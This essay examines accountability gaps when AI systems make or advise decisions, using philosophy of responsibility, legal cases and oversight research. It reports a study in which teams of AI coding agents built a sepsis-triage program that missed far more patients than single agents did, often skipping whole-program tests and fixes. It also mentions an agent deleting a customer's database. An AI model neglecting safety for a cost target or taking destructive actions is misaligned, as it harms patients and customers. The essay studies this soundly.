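# Accountability gaps in AI-mediated decisions: explanation, apology, repair and the appeal to total welfare

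## What it means for no one to answer for a decision

Public agencies, hospitals and companies use automated systems to make decisions that officials, doctors or drivers once made, or to advise the people who still make them. A person harmed by such a decision faces an accountability gap when she can get no explanation, apology or repair from anyone. Most of the philosophical writing on the subject concerns the narrower responsibility gap, in which it seems someone should be morally responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for moral responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced that term in 2004 for machines that learn from experience, whose makers can neither fully predict nor control them. Philosophers also discuss responsibility gaps in companies and committees that use no machines.

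In an invented case, a woman lives on a disability benefit. A model at the benefits agency matches her file with the earnings of another person of the same name and scores her as no longer eligible, so her payments stop. She calls the helpline, and the operator reads her the result from his screen. When she asks for the reason, he repeats the result.

No one has given her reasons, so she cannot tell whether the agency has confused her with someone else, changed a rule or begun to doubt her illness, and she does not know what to dispute. She has not received an apology either. The operator may say he is sorry, but he had no part in the decision and does not know whether it was wrong. Nobody has restored her position, which would mean restarting the payments, covering the rent she now owes and correcting the match before it stops her money again.

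### What "responsible" can mean

Whether anyone is responsible for her trouble depends on the kind of responsibility meant. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, draws on the philosopher David Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and openness to blame. Legal liability is a fourth kind.

An action is attributable to a person when others may fairly judge her character by it. If the operator is curt with every caller, his curtness is attributable to him even if he owes nobody an account of it. A person is answerable for an action when others can properly ask for her reasons, and she may owe those reasons to whoever she harmed. The manager who let the model stop payments without a human check is answerable for that choice. A person is also blameworthy if she is a fitting target of resentment, indignation or punishment. An official would be blameworthy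 if he knew the matching was faulty and left it running to meet a savings target. Liability is a duty, usually legal, to pay or to submit to a penalty. A statute might oblige the agency to pay the arrears with interest even if nobody there did anything wrong.

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes answering for an action from describing what happened by the kind of reason each involves. An eyewitness can report the causes of an accident, but an answerable person has to say what good she saw in acting as she did. An engineer's printout of the variables that lowered the claimant's score would therefore not explain the manager's choice.

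Da Silva notes that Smith, another philosopher of responsibility, would bring all three of Shoemaker's categories under answerability. The term "accountability" can also be confusing, because Shoemaker uses it for openness to blame while other writers use it for the duty to explain.

A person can cause a harm without being morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a laboratory scientist who stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would call her morally responsible for them. They would judge her differently if she had dropped the tube on purpose.

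Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out the usual requirements for blaming someone, beyond her having caused the outcome. She must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, which young children are not yet. She must have had control over what happened (the control condition). She must also have known that what she did was wrong or would turn out badly, or at least she should have known it (the knowledge condition). Coercion or innocent ignorance can excuse her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, the knowledge condition applies only to praise and blame for a particular thing, not to whether someone is a responsible sort of person or has responsibility for a task.

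Both conditions are open to argument. A driver who runs a red light because she never learned the rule cannot plead ignorance, since drivers ought to know it. The dispute about control is over how long it must last. Matthias, and later Robert Sparrow, who writes on autonomous weapons, require control over events as they unfold. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* rejects this with the case of a man with epilepsy who knows he may have a seizure, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, an agency that uses a model knowing it will sometimes wrongly stop someone's payments could not excuse itself on the grounds that no official chose to stop them in a particular case. The chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen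 the kind of harm that occurred.

### Three situations behind the same telephone call

The claimant's failure to get an answer is compatible with three quite different states of affairs.

Perhaps nobody is responsible. If the engineers tested the model carefully, the officials had good grounds to rely on it, and the false match arose from a combination of records that no one could have anticipated, then no one meets the conditions for blame.

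Someone may instead be responsible, but she cannot find out who. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this to stepping in chewing gum, where whoever dropped it did wrong but is long gone. In a benefits system, the person responsible is more likely to be hard to identify among colleagues. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, describe public bodies that pass data to one another and add to it at each step, so a wrong entry may result from many minor contributions and a citizen struggles to learn whom to approach. This is a version of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding a responsible person when many people each contributed a little.

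Or she may know whom to ask and still get no answer, because that person has no duty to respond, or no power to. The helpline operator is one example. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take another from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors who had built welfare systems for some US states could not, or would not, disclose why the systems had failed. Everyone knew who the contractors were, but voters cannot remove a contractor, and a company may have commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

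A responsibility gap in the strict sense exists only where nobody is responsible. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, call the problem ontological, meaning that it concerns whether anyone is responsible and not only whether people can find out who is. They deny that making a system transparent and tracing every causal link would solve it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, makes the same distinction and adds that when a legislature passes a law to "fill" a gap, it grants that the gap existed. Usage is not quite settled, though. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes dividing it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

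The claimant cannot see these differences, because she hears the same sentence in every case. They matter when someone tries to help her. An inquiry can find a hidden culprit, and a tribunal with power over the contractor can make people already identified answer. If no one was at fault, neither will find anyone to blame, but the agency could still tell her what went wrong and pay her what she is owed.

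Specialists can disagree about whether a case involves a responsibility gap. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge and nearly two hundred people died. Da Silva reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the disaster as a standard example of a gap, because the official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, yet the courts could identify no individual who was seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says there was no gap. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had made mistakes, so several people were responsible and the difficulty was working out how much responsibility each one bore. Da Silva's definition partly explains the dispute. He treats a gap as a mismatch of amounts, so one can exist even when some people are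 to blame, if their shares add up to less than the harm seems to call for. On that view, an inquiry could name every negligent person on the ferry and part of the gap could still remain.

### Four gaps, or five

Several authors have divided the responsibility gap by type of responsibility, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci list four gaps. A culpability gap exists when people can legitimately escape blame for a harm, as after an avoidable car crash that no single person could have predicted or prevented. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why she reached a diagnosis because she relied on an opaque system. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot account for their conduct as the political scientist Mark Bovens defines it, which means explaining and justifying it to a forum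 that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not see their duty to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. An example is a technology company manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a report that Bonnefon and other experts wrote for the European Commission in 2020, distinguishes five types of responsibility gap. Three concern past harm: gaps in culpability, in legal liability and in accountability, which in the report means only the duty to explain. The other two concern future risks. In an obligation gap, it is unclear who must do what to reduce those risks. In a virtue gap, people know their duties but lack the skill or motivation to carry them out, or fear for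 their jobs if they raise a concern. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sets the two classifications side by side and calls the report's liability gap a "compensation gap", a clearer name for what the victim lacks.

Neither list starts from the person harmed. Sorting the gaps by what the benefit claimant lacks gives a rather uneven result.

| What the claimant lacks | Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* |
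|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Public accountability gap; for a patient and her doctor, moral accountability gap | Accountability gap |
| Apology | No separate gap; culpability gap comes closest, since a full apology accepts blame | No separate gap; culpability gap comes closest |
| Repair | Culpability gap, for compensation; active responsibility gap, for changing the practice | Liability gap, for compensation; obligation and virtue gaps, for changing the practice |

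Both schemes cover explanation well, but neither has a row for apology. They cover repair only in part, because they treat it mainly as money paid after an accident, whereas the claimant's first wish is for the agency to reverse its decision.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* says that these responsibilities can fall on different people, so someone may owe an explanation without being open to blame or liable to pay. It also warns that insurance, or a manufacturer's advance promise to compensate, should not become a way to avoid the duty to explain. The report is less consistent about what causes the gaps. It attributes accountability gaps to a failure to set up mechanisms or tribunals where people must explain themselves, which fits the contractors who would not talk. Its summary attributes culpability gaps to a lack of clarity about who was responsible, which implies that someone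 is culpable but has not been identified. But the chapter's discussion defines a culpability gap as a case in which no human being may legitimately be held culpable.

Da Silva objects more broadly that the items on such lists have different causes and need different remedies, so fixing one may do nothing for the rest. A rule requiring explainable systems, for example, could close the public accountability gap without narrowing the culpability gap. He would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between the responsibility that seems due and the responsibility that anyone can actually bear. The longer lists are still useful for identifying what a particular victim lacks, as long as readers don't assume that the four gaps are instances of one problem.

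### The two halves of a gap claim

Someone who says there is a responsibility gap claims both that no one is responsible and that someone needs to be. For Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, the gap arises when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed for it. The second claim matters as much as the first. When a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken reasonable precautions, no one is responsible, but Da Silva observes that no party to the debate sees a gap there, because nobody reasonably expects a culprit.

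According to Da Silva, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposes that there is a gap only if a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible for it. A clerk who carelessly mixed up two files would be responsible, so the claimant's case passes this test. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think this is the wrong comparison because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a small child than a clerk, and nobody thinks blame is missing when a small child breaks something.

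There are two ways to deny a gap, and their objection takes the first, which is to deny that anyone needs to be held responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the "no-blame point": a bad outcome, even a tragic one, may be an accident. If a sober and careful driver crashes with the sun in her eyes, there is no blame to assign. The second way is to argue that someone is responsible after all. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do this with an "indirect-blame point": a drunk driver could not control his car, but he could have stayed out of it. Responsibility can also trace back to a different person, such as a safety officer whose oversight led to an injury on someone else's shift. For autonomous machines, *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) lists designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators as people who may bear such blame. Kiener also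 takes the second way, but in terms of answerability, and finds an abundance of answerable people where others find none.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also make a more ambitious argument, that the two halves, that blame is fitting and that no one can be blamed, contradict each other. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it. But nobody can have a reason to do what cannot be done. So if blame is fitting, it can be attributed, and the claim that no one can be blamed is false. The argument is valid, but it needs the strong reading, on which blame really is fitting. Da Silva's mismatch, like the definition of a responsibility gap as a harm for which it *seems* that someone should be responsible, involves only a conflict between a firm intuition and the standard theory of responsibility. Such a conflict can exist without contradiction, and it leaves open which of the two should be revised.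 Oimann and Tollon mention philosophers who would change the theory by adapting the conditions for responsibility until someone meets them.

Some writers accept that gaps exist but deny that they matter much. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey chapter, puts these writers in a separate category between the sceptics and those who are worried. Danaher goes further and would welcome some gaps.

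Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's two denials both concern blame, which limits how much they can help the woman on the telephone. If the false match was a pure accident, she has no one to blame and may not need to blame anyone. But she still needs to be told that her file contains another person's earnings, because otherwise she cannot contest the decision, and her rent is still due. If an engineer at a contractor is to blame for skipping a test, there is no responsibility gap, but she has never heard of the engineer, the operator has no number for him, and her payments are still stopped.

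## How automation removes the person who could answer

Before the agency bought its model, a caseworker would have decided the woman's claim by reading her file and applying a rule he could state. If he had confused her with someone else, she could have phoned him, and he had the authority to restart her payments. Many offices fell short of this long before computers. But automation can separately remove the person who knows her file, the rule he can state, her means of reaching him and his authority to correct the mistake. Losing any one of these may leave her without an answer.

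### Machines that learn

A caseworker can state the rule he follows because somebody wrote it. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines take away this ability. He starts with ordinary devices, whose manuals transfer control from the maker to the operator by telling the operator what to expect. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Both judgements assume that someone could have predicted how the device would behave.

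On his account, programmers lost that ability gradually. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct each one. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer sets the order of the steps, but she can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights, which she cannot read as rules, so she has to infer what it has learned by testing it. With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the weights may keep changing while the system is in use. Her tests then become outdated, and errors become a necessary part of how the system works.

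Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted this wait, and Matthias does not think the statistics settle who is responsible for it. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody can justly be blamed. He considers giving them up unrealistic because fixed programs cannot handle tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis.

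The argument is stronger for blame than for answerability. Matthias also describes a system that looks for lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the system's limits. But a healthy patient who receives a cancer diagnosis can still ask why the designers preferred that kind of error. They did not control her individual result, but they chose the balance of errors and can give her a good reason for it.

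Not every automated mistake involves learning. The claimant's false match could have come from a line of code comparing names, which any programmer could read. Many learning systems now in use keep the same weights between updates, so Matthias's point about constant change applies less to them than his point about unreadable weights.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the option that Matthias dismisses. He holds that a war can be just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be tried for the crime.

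The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. Once it learns from experience, Sparrow says, they control it no more than parents control children who have left home. The commanding officer could take responsibility, as he would for an artillery shell that lands in the wrong place. But that treats the aircraft as merely inaccurate, when the army bought it to select its own targets. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense unless it can suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commander to control them and understand too little to be responsible themselves. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy these weapons, because using them would wrong either the victims or the officer who took the blame.

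Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military chain of command already determines how responsibility is shared. That may work for an army, where every officer has a defined superior and duties, but a benefits agency and its software suppliers have no common commander. Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. He says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no more difficulty than other long-range weapons. His argument applies only to machines that act on ends of their own, and a model that scores benefit files has no such ends.

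### Many hands and missing records

The caseworker kept the evidence and the reasons together. An automated decision may instead depend on one company that trained the model, another that adapted it, a cloud host, a software supplier and the agency that acts on the result. According to Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), EU law is becoming clearer about which of them must explain the decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. Its logs may show what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but they often omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds that turned a score into a decision. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the decision, so testing the current one may reveal little about why a claim was refused. An agency that wants to explain why it stopped the payments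 may therefore be unable to find out.

This is the problem of many hands, with the technical addition that no one has kept a record of how the contributions fitted together. A well-known case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, if a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not, so the technician gave another dose. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the case to show how a crowd of programmers and executives can obscure the responsibility of the key individuals. Months of inquiry eventually established that the software was at fault and not the technicians. The number of people involved delayed that answer, but investigators could still find it because they had enough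 time and access, which a benefit claimant does not.

The word "autonomous" makes the search harder. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers after Kant call a being autonomous if it can give itself moral law. If a company says that its agent deleted a customer's database "autonomously", listeners may take the word in the philosophers' sense and stop asking who can answer for the deletion. Yet a person set the agent's permissions, and another approved its deployment. Medsker and Virmani also write that no individual fully controls what such systems do. Both can be true, and together they are closer to the problem of many hands than to Matthias's gap, because each person involved could still explain her own choice.

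### The reviewer who cannot review

Agencies often keep an official in the process to approve what the system recommends, which formally restores the caseworker. But the official may have a few minutes, a score and no independent evidence, so he can be blamed for a decision he was in no position to make. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

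Her cases are accidents, such as the crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded to a stall by raising the nose when they should have lowered it. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, only to come back whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots, and the articles mentioned only much further down that Airbus had known about the sensor problem.

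A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was looking down. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Elish does not argue against automation, and she notes that it has made flying much safer. Her cases differ from the claimant's because the public quickly got someone to blame, which made it easier to stop asking about everybody else's part in what happened.

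A reviewer deserves the role only if he can catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people were mostly unable to do what the policies asked of them, and he argued that the requirement gave agencies a false sense of security and let them and their vendors avoid accountability. Earlier experiments support his finding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which seeing a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. In another, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

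Newer studies look at AI agents, which carry out whole tasks and hand back finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a defect that passed the checks. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, clicks and heart responses, and asked how confident they were. Participants readily spotted faulty work when a check failed, but they often missed defects that passed the checks while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic tests, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one described checking at first, then stopping once the system seemed to be doing a good job.

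Better displays have not solved this so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's steps. With the existing display, they missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. All these samples are small or specialised, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial tasks. An official who has handled disability claims for twenty years might do better than a volunteer.

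The official would still find a wrongly stopped benefit hard to detect, because no check fails and the file looks like every other file. The claimant is the one who knows that something is wrong, so reviewers depend on her telephone call to alert them, and it helps only if it reaches a reviewer who can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) defines error detection as both recognising that a system is behaving inadequately and deciding whether to override it, and an official may lack the means to do either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing the work down.

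### Organisations with no one to ask

The helpline operator hears the complaint but cannot change the decision, and the people who could change it never hear the complaint. The economist Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls this kind of arrangement an accountability sink. One of his examples is the airline employee who has to tell a passenger that she has lost her seat. The employee has no power to depart from the policy, and the passenger's anger does not reach the managers who wrote it. Davies's rule is that people can be accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it, so the employee cannot be accountable for this one.

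An accountability sink can exist without computers or malice. Fixed rules can create one, but they also protect staff from pressure to favour their friends. Software makes a sink easier to build and harder to challenge, since an operator who once had to say "that is the policy" can now say that the system does not allow an exception.

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham introduced the term "agency laundering" in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). Someone launders her agency when she obscures her moral responsibility by having a technology or process act for her and letting it forestall demands for an account. Typically she claims that the process has some quality, such as neutrality or reliability, that makes further questions seem unnecessary. A manager who buys a model and relies on it is not laundering her agency if she admits that she chose it and explains why,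 because she has not obscured her responsibility.

In 2017 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica found that they could buy Facebook advertisements aimed at users under headings such as "Jew hater". Software had generated the headings from what people typed into their profiles, so no employee had written them. Rubel and his co-authors, who use this example, argue that Facebook was still responsible for selling audiences that it had left a machine to define, and that pointing to the algorithm obscured this. The example is imperfect because Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said publicly within days that the failure was the company's own.

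After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Another page of the site said the airline gave no such discount after travel, and the airline refused his claim. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

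In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, it owed Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

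The decision binds no other court, and the facts were simple, involving one company, its own website and a false statement that Moffatt could show in a screenshot. Still, it shows that a tribunal can hold someone liable for a machine's words when no employee chose them. The decision settled only liability, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Moffatt got his money without learning why the chatbot had misled him.

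### Teams of AI agents

A caseworker who notices a problem outside his own part of a file can still treat it as his responsibility. That habit can be lost when organisations divide work among several AI agents, as they have begun to do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. Each team had one project manager and eight coders, and each coder had its own module.

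Teams chose savings over patients more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Another AI model read the transcripts and found that agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. When the researchers controlled for those three behaviours, 84% of the average gap disappeared. They call the mechanism diffusion of responsibility, after the psychology of bystanders who each leave an emergency to the others.

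Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat, mutual review and telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, usually worked much better. Adding a safety document written by the project manager brought every model's team back to roughly the level of a single agent.

The evidence for the mechanism is good on this task and weaker elsewhere. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models, and the model that read the sepsis transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

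For someone with a complaint, the failure of shared responsibility is the more important result. The many answerable people Kiener describes may be little help to her if each can assume that another has checked. A safety lead makes harm less likely, but it is software, and a patient's family could not get an apology from it. The family would need a named person at the hospital with the same authority over the whole system.

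### A theorem about the limits of accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a more sweeping claim about groups of people and AI agents. Beyond a certain level of autonomy, they argue, no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can be legitimate. They represent responsibility for each type of outcome as shares, divided among the individual people and agents, and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

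- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: no one's share can be larger than the probability with which she could foresee the outcome, given what she knew and did.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share must reach some fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a diagnostic model sends its output to a treatment model, which advises a doctor, who sends updates back to the diagnostic model. Each AI agent has an autonomy score A between 0 and 1, calculated by multiplying how often it acts in ways its supervisor would not approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's.

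Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by Attributability only they can have shares of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − A, where A is the lowest autonomy score among the AI agents in the loop. By the Foreseeability Bound, n members can then have at most n(1 − A) of the responsibility between them. Completeness requires the shares to total 1, which is impossible when A is greater than 1 − 1/n, a threshold the paper calls the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. If A is 0.7, the three members can bear at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 of the responsibility, which leaves at least 0.1 unassigned.

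None of the paper's three worked examples crosses the threshold. The clinical system scores 0.175, the financial trading system scores 0.621, and the government system has no loop, so the theorem does not apply to it. The trading system passes the threshold only after the researchers manually raise its agents' autonomy. They also ran 3,000 randomly generated systems, but they acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency and not its fit to real institutions.

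The fit is poor, starting with the Foreseeability Bound. Under it, a driver who knowingly runs a 1% risk of hitting someone, and does hit someone, bears at most 1% of the responsibility. Courts and ordinary people instead ask whether she should have taken the risk, as with the man who drove despite his epilepsy. Her case also violates Completeness, even though no machine is involved. The axioms therefore conflict over rare harms in general. The proof that acceptable schemes exist below the threshold avoids this conflict only by assuming that the members' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1.

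The limit of 1 − A is also doubtful, because an outcome that happens nine times in ten is easy to foresee no matter how independent the agents are.

The completeness axiom treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide, but two people who plan a robbery together are each fully to blame. Under joint and several liability, which Tibebu and Shemtaga discuss, a victim can recover her whole loss from any one defendant. The axiom also requires someone to be responsible for every harm, even a pure accident, so it rules out the "no-blame point" by definition.

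The model's largest omission is organisations. It contains individual humans and AI agents but no companies or public bodies, so Air Canada could not appear in it. It also takes the feedback loop as given, so whoever decided to build the loop has no share in the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions. Tribunals already do something like this when they hold a company liable. The model is still useful as a warning to designers that feedback between people and highly independent agents makes individual foresight harder, and that they can avoid this by breaking the loop or giving the agents less freedom.

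### What comes from the technology and what someone chose

Fairly little of this comes from the technology itself, though even an agency with the best intentions could not read a neural network's weights as a list of reasons or find every error in advance by testing. Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents is a mixed case, because no one designed it, but someone chose to use a team of agents and can appoint a lead.

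The other obstacles result from people's decisions. Managers decide what the logs record, whether a supplier must hand over its evidence, how much work the reviewer has, and whether he can overrule the score. Governments can also remove the reviewers, as Australia did in its Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts automatically. Agency laundering is by definition done by a person or company. An accountability sink may result from many small cost cuts without anyone intending it, but someone still has the power to give the operator a number to call.

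Some of these institutions have less choice than others. Sparrow expects armies to abandon human approval even if they would rather keep it, because battles may move faster than a person can decide and an enemy without such checks would have the advantage. The pressure on a hospital comes from a shortage of pathologists. The benefits agency has no opponent to keep up with, and it could keep paying the claimant for another week while someone compared the two files.

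## Who is answerable when no one is at fault

Suppose an inquiry finds that the claimant's false match was an accident that no one could have foreseen. On the standard philosophical view of answerability, nobody then has anything to answer for. Its best-known defenders, T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and David Shoemaker, hold that people answer for whatever reflects their judgement, and an unforeseeable error doesn't reflect anyone's judgement. But if an official ignores complaints because he thinks most claimants lie, others can ask him to defend that opinion.

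As Kiener explains, Shoemaker counts a harm as reflecting someone's judgement if the person still endorses their reason for acting, despite the harm, or if it makes sense for them to look back at how they decided and change something to prevent it from happening again. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Neither condition holds, because the driver had no reason to hit anyone and has nothing to change. Shoemaker accepts that the driver is therefore not answerable for the accident.

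Many AI developers, though perhaps fewer than it seems, are in the same position as a driver who did everything right and still caused harm. The driver can only go on driving as before, but an engineer who learns of a new kind of failure can usually add a test for it. It is debatable whether adding the test corrects her earlier judgement or simply uses information she did not have before.

### Answerability without fault

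Kiener thinks the driver does owe the child's family an answer. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it (the causation clause) and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind (the obligation clause). Drivers have an obligation to guard against collisions, and this driver caused one, so he is answerable even though he took every reasonable precaution. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability, borrowing the term from law, where strict liability does not depend on intention, recklessness or negligence.

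Strict answerability is much milder than strict liability, under which a company must pay even if it proves that it took every care. Under strict answerability, proof of care is a good answer and can protect the driver from blame. He still has to acknowledge his part in the accident, tell the family how he tried to prevent it and assure them that he shares their values. The answer does not have to be technical, and a few words may be enough, such as "I did my best, but I failed". Kiener thinks he owes them this even if they already know he was not at fault, because they may need to hear it from him.

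Kiener supports this view with an argument from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A father who had good reason to take his children to the beach today but did not should take them tomorrow, make it up to them in some other way or at least apologise. This holds even if he was justified in staying at home.

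Unlike the father, the driver did everything his obligation required. Kiener replies that there is still a shortfall, since the driver took precautions to keep pedestrians safe and hit one anyway. To work out the next best thing for the driver to do, Kiener first rules out dismissing the accident as bad luck that has nothing to do with him. Other philosophers have called that response "callous" and "appalling". It would also harm the family further by showing them disrespect, which is known as expressive harm. An answer avoids this by recognising that the accident has connected the driver to the family, and by giving the people who suffered most a right to demand something from him.

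Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument, and parts of it are stronger than others. If the driver's reason was to take care, he fully acted on it, so under Gardner's principle he has nothing more to do. If his reason was that the child should not come to harm, he still has plenty to do, but every passer-by had that reason too. The argument from disrespect is better. A passenger in the lorry would also be callous to shrug, but she could tell the family only what she saw, whereas the driver could tell them what care he took and why, which no one else can do.

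Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for reasons they had a chance to respond to, and the driver had no such chance at the moment of the accident. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, repeat Kiener's reply that the driver had a chance earlier. When he checked his brakes or slowed down near a school, he was already responding to the reasons against hitting a child.

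That reply works only for kinds of harm that people can guard against, so whether anyone is answerable can depend on how broadly the harm is described. The engineers who built the benefits model could take precautions against wrongly stopped payments, so they are answerable if the harm is described that way. But nobody is answerable if it is described as a false match from this exact combination of records, which nobody could have guarded against. Kiener speaks of the risks normally associated with an activity, which favours the broader description. But a machine might one day cause a kind of harm that nobody had associated with it, and strict answerability would not cover that.

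### Carol, Dan and the crash

Many people contribute to an AI system, whereas a lorry has one driver, so Kiener tests the causation clause on several versions of a self-driving car crash. Carol led the work on the car's software, Dan operates the car, and neither is at fault.

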